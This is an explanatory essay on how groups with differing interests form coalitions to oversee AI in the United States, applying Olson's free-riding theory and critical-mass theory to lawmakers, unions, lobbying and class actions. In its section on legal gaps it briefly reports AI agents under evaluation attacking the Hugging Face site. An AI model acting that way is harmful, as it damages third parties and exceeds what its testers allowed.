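# How groups with divergent interests form coalitions to oversee AI

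## Who oversees AI and what each group wants

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means inspecting, limiting or punishing the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them. No single body does this in the United States. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have passed AI laws of their own. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unions, parents, researchers, company employees and some AI firms also press for rules, for their own reasons.

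An *overseer* is a person or body with some power to inspect, limit or punish the makers or users of an AI system, or to press others to do so. A *coalition* is a set of groups that keep separate aims and organisations but act together on at least one demand. Three speakers on a panel in Washington in December 2026 were not a coalition in this sense, because they shared a concern but no demand. A Republican legislator from Utah, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight, but they disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

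### Collective goods and free riding

Suppose a few residents of a busy street spend their evenings petitioning the council for a pedestrian crossing. Once the council builds it, neighbours who didn't help can use it too. The crossing is a *collective good*, a benefit that reaches every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. *Free riding* means enjoying such a good while leaving the work to others. It doesn't require bad character, since a neighbour may want the crossing badly and still think that one more volunteer would change nothing.

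In September 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring AI firms to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1m, and New York followed three months later with faster disclosure and larger fines, as Hindustan Times reported. California's law protects residents who have never heard of it as much as those who campaigned for it. In the terms used in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), this benefit is not *excludable*, because nobody can restrict it to the campaigners, and not *rivalrous*, because one resident's safety does not use up another's. Private and group interests are harder to align over such a benefit than over an excludable one.

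Gaps in the law also affect everyone alike. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's reporting rule did not apply because the attack happened during an evaluation designed to elicit bad behaviour. Closing that gap would again benefit people who did nothing to close it. Eight in ten Americans favour regulation even if it slows innovation, according to polls reported by Hindustan Times. But working to pass a law takes effort that merely favouring one does not.

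The mismatch between who pays to reduce a risk and who benefits is most extreme for the largest risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Jason Matheny's argument that human extinction is a market failure because a person who pays to reduce the risk gets no perceptible benefit from the payment. By contrast, some overseers fight for benefits that go mostly to their own members, such as job guarantees in a union contract. This difference helps explain why some groups campaign much harder than others.

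### The groups and their powers

Legislators can pass laws, summon witnesses and open investigations. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, their incoming committee chairs promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales, data centres and surveillance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some of those chairs reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions. State legislators similarly worry about losing authority to Congress. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a freeze is a form of *preemption*, a national law or order that prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules.

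State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a new statute. On 14 October 2026 eight of them, seven of them Republicans according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, filed separate suits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children, and they want court orders, civil penalties and damages (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). The allegations have not yet been proved in court. Three weeks before the suits, 26 attorneys general, including only Arizona's from the group of eight, wrote to Congress to ask for federal regulation (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

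Federal agencies can oversee AI companies, but they can also restrain others who try to. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed to treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both actions.

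Unlike the other groups, courts can act only in a dispute that somebody else brings. A judge can then order a firm to change its product, award damages or strike down a statute, but the dispute may end before the judge rules. Colorado, for example, rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought.

Unions can negotiate AI safeguards without new laws. City workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1% in October 2026 to authorise a strike, with AI safeguards among their demands. They then won a three-year contract that requires the city to retrain or transfer workers whose jobs automation threatens, rather than dismiss them, as the Greek business site newmoney reported in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that other unions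 have bargained for limits on surveillance. But an arbitration board in Ontario rejected a hospital workers' union's request for advance notice of planned AI use, calling it too onerous, according to Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards*.

Labour is also divided. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, asks for worker input into research and development as well as at the bargaining table (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The building trades already profit from the data-centre boom (Hsu and Martin, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, 2026), so they have something to lose from a halt to construction. Actors' and writers' unions are fighting separately over consent and payment for training data, according to Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. However, copyright is also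 among the AFL-CIO's principles, as listed in The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches "Workers First Initiative on AI"*.

Campaigners for children's safety disagree about remedies. According to Gage, Fairplay and its allies want companies to owe children a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also want accountability but oppose age checks, which they regard as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet.

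Researchers disagree about which harms matter most. Safety researchers worry mainly about catastrophes, including human extinction. AI ethics researchers point to bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers today, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains. The groups differ less on technical work than on politics. Critch and Krueger, who write about extinction risk, expected joint work to be fruitful because many of their problems have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics. Groups also adopt one another's arguments. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, has adopted the warning that rogue AI agents could wipe out humanity, in a statement covered by VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*.

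Employees know what happens inside the companies and can resign publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio credits his claims with prompting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others to call for a slowdown. Employees who speak out without resigning face a different risk. A failed Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

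Some AI firms also want rules, provided that the rules bind their competitors. Anthropic has cited the federal regulators of aviation and of food and drugs as models, and Google has suggested an industry standards body like the one for American brokers. A common rule lets a cautious firm stay cautious without losing customers to a less cautious one. It may also burden smaller rivals most. Firms' stated support for regulation is a poor guide to which proposals they will back. Hindustan Times found that, as of September 2026, Anthropic's support for California's law was the only case of a lab fully backing a major state or federal proposal.

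| Group | Power | Wants | Fears losing | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Laws, hearings, investigations | Rules on safety, children, data centres and surveillance | Committee jurisdiction; in the states, the right to legislate | Lau and colleagues; Broadband Breakfast |
| Agencies and attorneys general | Lawsuits, penalties, policy statements | Attorneys general: federal standards that states can enforce. Federal agencies: fewer conflicting state laws | Authority, each to the other | Illinois Attorney General; Broadband Breakfast |
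| Courts | Orders, damages, striking down laws | No programme of their own | No stake as a party, though cases can lapse | Broadband Breakfast |
| Unions | Bargaining, strikes, lobbying | Notice of AI use, retraining, limits on monitoring | Jobs; in the building trades, data-centre work | newmoney; Hsu and Martin |
| Parents' groups | Publicity, lobbying, lawsuits | A duty of care towards children | Children's safety and the state laws that protect it | Gage |
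| Artists and rights holders | Strikes, copyright claims | Consent and payment for training data | Income, to systems trained on their work | Gage; The School Leader |
| Safety researchers | Expertise, public warnings | Binding rules on the most capable systems | Human control of AI | Texas Public Radio |
| AI ethics researchers | Evidence of existing harms | Action on bias, surveillance and concentrated power | Attention to present harms | Texas Public Radio |
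| Company employees | Inside knowledge, resignation | Safer development, protection for whistleblowers | Their jobs | Texas Public Radio; Broadband Breakfast |
| AI firms that want rules for rivals | Money, technical knowledge | Standards that bind competitors | Ground to less careful rivals | Hindustan Times |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), in an edition updated after the November elections, divides US AI politics differently, into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Tech Right opposes most regulation and believes that it entrenches established firms. AI Safety wants binding rules on the leading labs. The AI Populists object to who controls the technology. This is one advocacy body's classification. Texas Public Radio separates safety advocates from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that funds much of their work,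 and adds a camp that regards AI as a normal technology. Perhaps Gage's most useful observation is that the factions understand "safety" differently. Two groups can therefore sign the same statement about safety but want different laws. One faction means preventing extinction, another means preventing discrimination and a third means protecting children, while the Tech Right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture, the turning of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest.

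### Breadth, blocking and enacting

A coalition's *breadth of membership* is how different its groups are from one another, and its *breadth of demands* is how many separate measures it asks for. The two vary independently. Progressives and libertarians in Congress disagree about most of what government should do but have long opposed surveillance together. Their alliance has broad membership but a single concern. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has begun planning to use that common ground on AI. The 26 attorneys general have a narrower membership and broader demands. They come from both parties but all hold the same kind of office, and their five demands include expert-led testing standards, international cooperation on the pace of AI, and a ban on preemption.

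Counting demands takes some judgement, because several requests can concern a single issue. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* describes letters from December 2026 in which Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of state and local prosecutors, made five requests to AI companies. All five concern chatbots and guns, so the group is narrow in both its membership and its demands. It is rarer for a group to be broad in both, though the September 2026 assembly where the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both spoke came close.

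Coalitions form either to stop a measure (a *blocking coalition*) or to pass one (an *enacting coalition*). On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators who wanted strict state laws and senators who only wanted states to decide could cast the same vote. Supporters of Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, needed the legislature to pass a particular text and the governor to accept it. He signed it in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

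A coalition trying to pass a law has to keep agreeing as the text changes. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill covering the developers of the largest AI models, began with a Democratic and a Republican author. Lau and colleagues report that by December 2026 the Democrat, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, and the Republican, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. So a lopsided vote to block something is weak evidence that the same people could pass a law together.

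### Five views of how such groups combine

Theorists and campaigners give five competing accounts of what happens when groups like these try to act together:

- The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to organise, because each member can free ride on the rest.
- Critical-mass theorists reply that differences among members help, because a few people with unusual interest or resources can pay for the good themselves or get others started.
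- Critics of elite capture expect the best-placed members to take over a shared programme's benefits or its agenda.
- Advocates of narrow, concrete demands hold that groups with clashing values can still combine on one measure, each for its own reasons.
- Advocates of a broad platform answer that isolated measures leave the balance of power as it was, so that allies need a common programme.

The accounts differ on whether narrow demands succeed where broad ones fail, whether the group that pays for a campaign sets its terms, and whether a coalition lasts beyond the fight that brought its members together.

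## The view that large groups fail to organise

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the members of a large group can all want the same thing, value it far more than the money and effort needed to get it, and still do nothing. Until the 1960s, many economists and political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it. They expected workers who stood to gain from a union to form one, and firms that stood to gain from a cartel to collude.

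Someone who wants a law on AI safety can free ride on its campaigners, like the neighbours who left the pedestrian crossing to others. She also can't bargain with the law's other supporters the way two firms that want the same tax break can. Each firm can refuse to lobby unless the other does, and each will notice if the other shirks. In *collective action*, an encyclopaedia entry on his theory, Olson (2008) explains that such bargaining disappears in very large groups because one person's refusal has no perceptible effect on anyone else, so it gives nobody a reason to change course.

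This argument holds even if people are well informed and agree on the goal. Olson even claimed that an unselfish member of a large group would not contribute, because a sacrifice that makes no noticeable difference helps nobody. Judging by the numbers below, that claim is the weakest part of his case.

### When one member will pay for everyone

A collective good costs C to obtain and is worth Vg to the whole group and Vi to one member, whose share of the group's gain is Fi = Vi/Vg. A member who pays the full cost ends up with Vi − C, which is positive only if Vi is greater than C. Dividing both sides by Vg gives Olson's condition that a member will pay alone only if Fi is greater than C/Vg.

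If at least one member meets this condition, the group is *privileged*, and it will probably get some of the good without any organisation. A *latent* group is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and its members won't contribute without some separate incentive. An *intermediate* group, such as a dozen mid-sized firms, falls between the two. No member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the others notice if one of them doesn't contribute. Olson thought such a group might or might not obtain the good, depending on whether its members coordinated.

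Suppose a law requiring independent audits of AI systems is worth $1 billion to 100 million users, or $10 each, and a successful campaign for it costs $20 million. To gain from funding the campaign alone, a user would need more than 2% of the total benefit ($20 million divided by $1 billion), but each user gets only 0.000001%. If everyone contributed equally, each user would pay 20 cents for a benefit of $10. But if each dollar raises the chance of success in proportion, one user's 20 cents raises it by only one in 100 million, which is worth a ten-millionth of a dollar to that user.

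Now suppose that five firms would each save $200 million if the law failed, and that defeating it also costs $20 million. Their combined stake is $1 billion, the same as the users'. But each firm's share is 0.2, ten times what the condition requires, so any one of them would profit by paying for the whole campaign. The firms are therefore a privileged group, while the users are a latent one.

The example assumes that success is certain once somebody pays. Real campaigns often fail, and two opposing campaigns can't both succeed. If the $20 million only improves the odds, a firm will pay alone if its money raises the chance of defeating the law by more than 10 percentage points, since a tenth of $200 million is $20 million. Uncertainty might therefore deter the firms, but it makes no difference to the users, none of whom would pay alone even for a guaranteed win. The firms also have a milder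 free-riding problem, because each would rather one of the other four paid.

The same numbers are evidence against what Olson wrote about unselfish people. Each dollar spent on the users' campaign brings about $50 of benefit on average, nearly all of it to strangers. Someone who cares about strangers therefore has a good reason to give that dollar, even if no individual stranger notices the difference. Olson's argument is strongest for people who count only their own gains, and it doesn't rule out donors and volunteers who also count other people's.

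Even privileged groups usually get too little of the good. A stricter audit law, for example, takes more campaigning. A member who receives a tenth of the group's gain will stop paying for the campaign once the next dollar brings the group less than $10, but the group would benefit from more spending until the next dollar brought in only $1.

### A game with five players

Economists often model the problem as a small game. Five people each decide whether to make one contribution. Each contribution costs the giver 8 and gives all five people, including the giver, a benefit of 5.

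| Number of others who give | Result for a player who holds back | Result for a player who gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 17 |

In every row, a player is 3 better off holding back, because a contribution always returns 5 to the giver and costs 8. So nobody gives, and the total is 0. If all five gave, each would receive 25 and pay 8, leaving 17 each and 85 in total. All five would prefer this, but promises alone won't produce it, since each player does better by breaking the promise once the others have paid. Olson's condition leads to the same result, because one contribution is worth 25 to the group and costs 8, so the required share is 0.32, and each player's share is only 0.2.

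Free riding wastes more as the group grows. If all N players gave, they would gain N(5N − 8) in total, which is 420 for ten people and 49,200 for a hundred. But each player gains 3 by holding back in a group of any size, so even two players would give nothing. The game supports the claim that free riding wastes more in larger groups, but not the stronger claim that larger groups are less likely to act. For that, Olson needs either benefits that shrink as more people share them or members who stop noticing one another. The objection from jointness of supply, a main argument of the critical-mass theorists, starts from this gap between the two claims.

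Different rules can remove the temptation. Suppose that a contribution costs 5 and that all five players split the cost equally, whoever makes it. Each contribution brings every player a benefit of 4, but only once at least three people have contributed. If everyone contributes, each player receives 20 and pays 5, ending with 15. If one player then drops out, that player receives 16 and pays 4, ending with 12, so nobody drops out. But nobody wants to go first, because one or two contributions cost everybody something and achieve nothing. The group can therefore settle with everyone contributing, for a total of 75, or with nobody contributing, for a total of 0. A campaign for a law is similar because falling short of a majority achieves nothing, but campaigners usually can't charge people who don't take part.

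### Selective incentives, by-products and federations

Governments solve the problem of getting people to contribute by taxing them. Olson observed that large groups that stay organised for long nearly always have some substitute for taxation. He called these substitutes *selective incentives*, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. His standard example was the closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members. Workers there pay dues to keep their jobs, even if they disagree with the union's aims.

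An AI clause in an American union contract is a collective good for the workforce rather than a selective incentive, because the contract normally covers everyone in the bargaining unit, members or not. One example is the retraining guarantee that Oakland's city workers won in 2026. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, public-sector unions in the United States can't charge non-members a fee for bargaining on their behalf. The Writers Guild of America, which struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how Hollywood studios use AI, came closer to offering a selective incentive. Writers who work regularly for the big studios generally have to join the guild, and during the strike it warned non-members that it would refuse them future membership if they wrote for the struck companies. This gave young writers a strong reason to respect the picket line even if they didn't care about AI.

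An organisation can also sell people something they want for themselves and lobby with the proceeds. Olson called such lobbying a *by-product*. American farm organisations, for example, get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurers pay to farmers, which gives the organisations money for politics. The clearest case in AI is probably AARP, which represents older Americans and attracts members with discounts and insurance offers. It lobbied on age discrimination in AI hiring in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $3.9 million on all its lobbying that quarter, so the part for AI may have been small. Members helped pay for the AI lobbying, though few can have joined AARP to influence hiring software.

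Olson's other remedy was to build a large organisation out of small ones. In a group of twenty, colleagues notice who stays away from a meeting, and their disapproval works as a penalty. The AFL-CIO, which has its own AI programme, is a federation of unions that consist of local branches. It can speak for millions of workers, while its members recruit and picket alongside people they may know. But the member unions don't all want the same thing, as the building trades' interest in data centres shows.

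These remedies are easiest to use for people who are already well placed. Olson noted that doctors and lawyers usually organised before skilled workers did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. The unemployed can't make union membership a condition of employment, because they have no jobs. Some of the people AI could harm most are in a similar position. A job applicant rejected by hiring software has no workplace to picket, and may never learn that software made the decision. Olson later built a theory of "distributional coalitions" on this inequality, but that theory bears more on who takes over a coalition than on whether one forms.

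### How a class action pays its organisers

In an American class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Class members who don't opt out can share in the award even if they had no part in the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers usually charge nothing in advance, but if they win, the court can grant them a fee from the award before the members receive their shares. This comes close to a tax, since everyone who benefits also pays without having to be persuaded.

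*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest example so far in AI. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books to train its models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was lawful but let the claim over the company's library of pirated copies go forward. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 books before fees and expenses. Authors often have to split the payment for each book with their publishers.

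An author with one book on the list thus had a share of about two millionths of the total gain, or $3,100, and suing alone could easily have cost her more than that. The lawyers had far more to gain, because each percentage point of the fund that the court awards them is worth $15 million. A 10% fee, for example, would give them about 48,000 times the stake of an author with one book. With that much at stake, a law firm can afford to pay for years of litigation itself and accept the risk of losing.

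This only works for legal wrongs to which a dollar value is attached. American copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time, so the authors' lawyers could multiply that figure by hundreds of thousands of books. Nobody has set a dollar value on the slightly lower risk each user would face if companies tested their models better. The Bartz settlement also covered only Anthropic's past conduct. It compensated authors but gave no one the power to inspect what AI companies do next.

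### Majority opinion and paid lobbyists

If Olson is right, the many Americans who want AI regulation should be poorly organised, and the few companies with most at stake should be well organised. Polls leave little doubt that many Americans do want regulation. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The figure was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day.

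Other polls from the same autumn asked different questions and found smaller majorities. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64%. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

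But many people don't feel that AI harms them personally. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for themselves. On Olson's account, someone who expects the harm to fall mostly on other people has even less reason to contribute to a campaign against it.

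The other half of the prediction concerns organisation. The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. Its report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

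| Employer | Lobbyists on AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Adobe | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 45 |

*The eight largest employers, as counted by Tanglis and O'Grady. The lobbyists also work on other issues.*

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 hirings, or 82%, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for 1,094, or 18%. Each hiring is a pairing of one lobbyist with one client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or business associations. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* had already put the corporate share at 85% in 2023, but that count left out data centres, so the two figures don't show a decline.

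Olson's theory fits this pattern well, but the 82% does not measure how many lobbyists oppose regulation. A disclosure form lists the subject of the lobbying but not necessarily the client's position, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also cautions. The corporate clients include record companies, which lobbied in 2023 on how AI firms may use creative work, and Anthropic, which has supported more regulation than its rivals. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

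Many of these lobbyists also had their jobs before AI became an issue. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of their 31 largest employers includes Walmart, Medtronic and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* describes how military contractors have added AI to their existing work on weapons and budgets. A company that already has a Washington office can take up another subject at little extra cost. This is Olson's by-product mechanism again, but here it favours business. The Chamber of Commerce is harder for him to explain, because it represents very many firms and still tops the list. Olson would look for services that firms join to obtain, or for a few large members that pay most of the bills.

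Companies have more money than individual citizens, but not more than all citizens together. Citizens lack a way to collect their money, and this explains the imbalance better than a shortage of money does. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, and Exame puts their combined spending at $5.8 million. If 76% of American adults think that the government does too little, that is about 200 million people, and three cents from each would match that spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI work in the first three quarters of 2025, which would still be less than 50 cents each.

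It's less clear that free riding explains why Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. A free rider knows what she wants but leaves others to work to get it. Some of the majority who support regulation may not care very much about it. Navigator Research found that Americans want politicians to prioritise AI more than before, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Supporters of regulation also want different things. The federal proposals that Hindustan Times described in September 2026 ranged from a ban on "superintelligent" AI to outside evaluation of models and compulsory government testing. A large majority might favour "more regulation" without a majority favouring any one of these proposals. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would have to ask supporters of a particular bill how much they care about it and what they have done to help it pass.

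Counting lobbyists doesn't show how much they achieve, either. Tanglis and O'Grady blame them for stifling federal regulation, but their data cover who hired whom, not what happened to bills. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, offers some support for their claim, based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, although most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. If the experts are right, lobbying disclosures miss much of what companies do to influence policy.

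The state laws are a better test of Olson's milder prediction, that groups get some of a collective good but too little of it. California and New York passed safety laws. According to Hindustan Times, both laws would have had higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose supporters include an OpenAI co-founder. This fits the prediction if the stronger versions were better laws. But Olson's account of the typical member doesn't explain why anyone drafted these laws and campaigned for them, mostly for the benefit of residents who did nothing.

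## The view that differences among members help

To explain how campaigns like those in California and New York start, critical-mass theorists look at a group's *critical mass*, the few highly interested or well-resourced members whose contributions supply the collective good or prompt others to contribute. If members differ enough, one may act even though the average member would not.

Differences among members might also help a campaign win once it is running. When a business association and a civil-rights group back the same bill, lawmakers may conclude that it has broad support. Most of the evidence that such differences help campaigns win comes from statistical studies of lobbying.

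### What a campaign costs as the group grows

Olson claimed that large groups are less likely than small ones to obtain any of a collective good. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), replied that this depends on the good's *jointness of supply*, the degree to which it costs the same however many people benefit from it. A bridge has high jointness because it costs the same to build whether a hundred people cross it or a million. Lunch for a meeting has none because each guest needs another meal.

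Olson is right when jointness is low. Oliver and Marwell imagined a university department whose members share computer terminals and buy them out of their research grants. A department of 100 needs ten times as many terminals as a department of 10, so one extra terminal shortens the queue only a tenth as much. A professor in the larger department would have to value computer access ten times as highly to justify buying one.

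The cost of campaigning for a law depends little on how many people the law affects. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up after themselves costs about the same. Similarly, campaigners for an AI law like California's have to draft a bill and persuade legislators to vote for it, which would be much the same work in a state with a tenth of California's population.

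Oliver and Marwell treated the cost of a campaign as independent of the number of people it would benefit. That assumption is reasonable for drafting a bill or bringing a lawsuit, but less reasonable for a long fight against well-funded opponents. A law that protects more people often binds more firms, and those firms may spend more to defeat it, which forces the campaigners to spend more too.

### Members with unusually large stakes

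When the cost of acting is fixed, whether a group acts depends on whether any member gains enough to pay it. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) describes a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. The closure would take $20,000 off the value of each home, or $20 million in total, and a lawyer could certainly prevent it for $100,000. If every household owns one home, none will hire the lawyer alone, because the fee is five times what each would lose. If a developer instead owns 50 of the homes and is about to sell them, the neighbourhood's total loss is still $20 million, but his share is $1 million, so he could pay the whole fee and still come out $900,000 ahead.

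The political scientist Russell Hardin describes a similar real case. An industrialist who stood to gain $15 million from a change in the tax rules was prepared to give politicians $27,000 to get it. Other people would gain $150 million from the same change, but he didn't need their help.

Olson called such cases privileged groups. Oliver and Marwell added that a large group is more likely to be privileged than a small one, because it is more likely to contain an unusual member. In their example, a university computer centre wants to join BITNET, an early network between universities, and one user must pay the whole fee from her own funds. Suppose 1 user in 100 has both the interest and the money. The chance that none of n users does is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

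| Users | Expected number who would pay alone | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

This calculation works only if some people would pay for the good alone. If a good is so expensive that nobody would, the chance is zero in a group of any size. The calculation also leaves out the milder free-riding problem among the ten willing users at the largest centre. Oliver and Marwell compared this problem to a power cut, when many people assume that a neighbour has already phoned the electricity company, yet somebody nearly always phones. A phone call takes much less money and effort than a political campaign, so the comparison may be too hopeful.

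Most campaigns cost more than any one supporter will give. Oliver and Marwell use the example of computer users who want a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If they would all give the same amount, it takes 25 of them to buy the program. If some would give more than others, a smaller number of the most generous can buy it, and larger groups contain more of these generous users.

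| Willingness to give (average $5) | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the same | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Normal distribution (most people near $5) | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Skewed distribution (a few people far above $5) | 15 | 9 | 7 |

*Smallest number of contributors who could raise $125.*

In the normally distributed group of 10,000, the two most generous people would give $9 each, while the most generous person in the skewed group of the same size would give $22. Oliver and Marwell described both distributions as having a standard deviation of $1, but the proportions they listed for the skewed one imply about $2.25. So the fall from 16 contributors to 7 comes from a wider spread as well as the skew.

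The table takes people's willingness to give as fixed and doesn't explain why anyone would give $5 for a program that she could use for free. It does show that organising is easier when 7 people have to be persuaded instead of 25. Those 7 still have to find one another among 10,000, which is easier for some groups than for others. Oliver and Marwell observed that very rich people tend to know other very rich people, and that the residents a new expressway would hurt most live next to each other along its route. Job applicants rejected by hiring software don't tend to know each other or live near each other.

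In the earlier example of an audit law, all 100 million users had the same $10 stake, and none of them would pay for the $20 million campaign. Suppose instead that one user in a million cares enough to give $200,000. Those 100 people could together pay for the whole campaign. A country with 10 million users would have only ten such people and would raise $2 million, although its campaign might cost nearly as much as the larger country's. AI safety advocacy somewhat resembles the campaign with 100 large donors, because the effective altruism movement supplies much of its funding (whether large funders then control a campaign is a separate dispute). But Oliver and Marwell noted that the large contributions to social movements are usually time and energy rather than money.

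### When one contribution encourages the next

The developer could pay enough to guarantee success, but many contributors only make success more likely, and how much each one helps depends on what others have already done. Economists call the relation between contributions and results a *production function*. It is *decelerating* if each contribution adds less than the one before, and *accelerating* if each adds more.

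Oliver and colleagues illustrated both diminishing and increasing returns with residents phoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80% and the fourth to 85%. In a poor area with little political influence, it takes 20 calls to reach 1% and another 20 to reach 10%. The next 20 worry the officials and raise the chance to 90%.

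In the middle-class area, a couple of residents secure most of the benefit for everybody, and the rest have little reason to join in. The order in which people act can change the result. Suppose that Ann values the repair at $12 and Bob at $3, and that each can make one call, which costs $1 in time and trouble. The first call raises the chance of a repair by 40 percentage points and the second by 30. If Ann calls first, Bob doesn't call, because the extra 30 points are worth only 90 cents to him. If Bob decides first, he calls, because 40 points are worth $1.20 to him. Ann then calls too, because the extra 30 points are worth $3.60 to her, and the chance of a repair is 70% instead of 40%.

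But if Bob foresees this, he will wait for Ann. Her call alone gives him a 40% chance, worth $1.20, at no cost. If they both call, he gets a 70% chance, worth $2.10, but pays $1, which leaves him with $1.10. Oliver and colleagues concluded that decelerating returns encourage people with a modest interest to hold back, as Bob does, because they expect somebody keener to act.

The poor area has the opposite problem. Each of the first 20 calls adds a twentieth of a percentage point on average, so a resident would have to value the repair at 2,000 times the trouble of calling to make one of them. Each of the last 20 adds four points, so a resident who values the repair at more than 25 times the trouble will call. Probably nobody will start unless something like a tenants' group arranges the first 40 calls, after which many others may follow. Differences in resources matter more here because somebody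 needs enough resources to get the calls started, while differences in interest matter with both kinds of production function.

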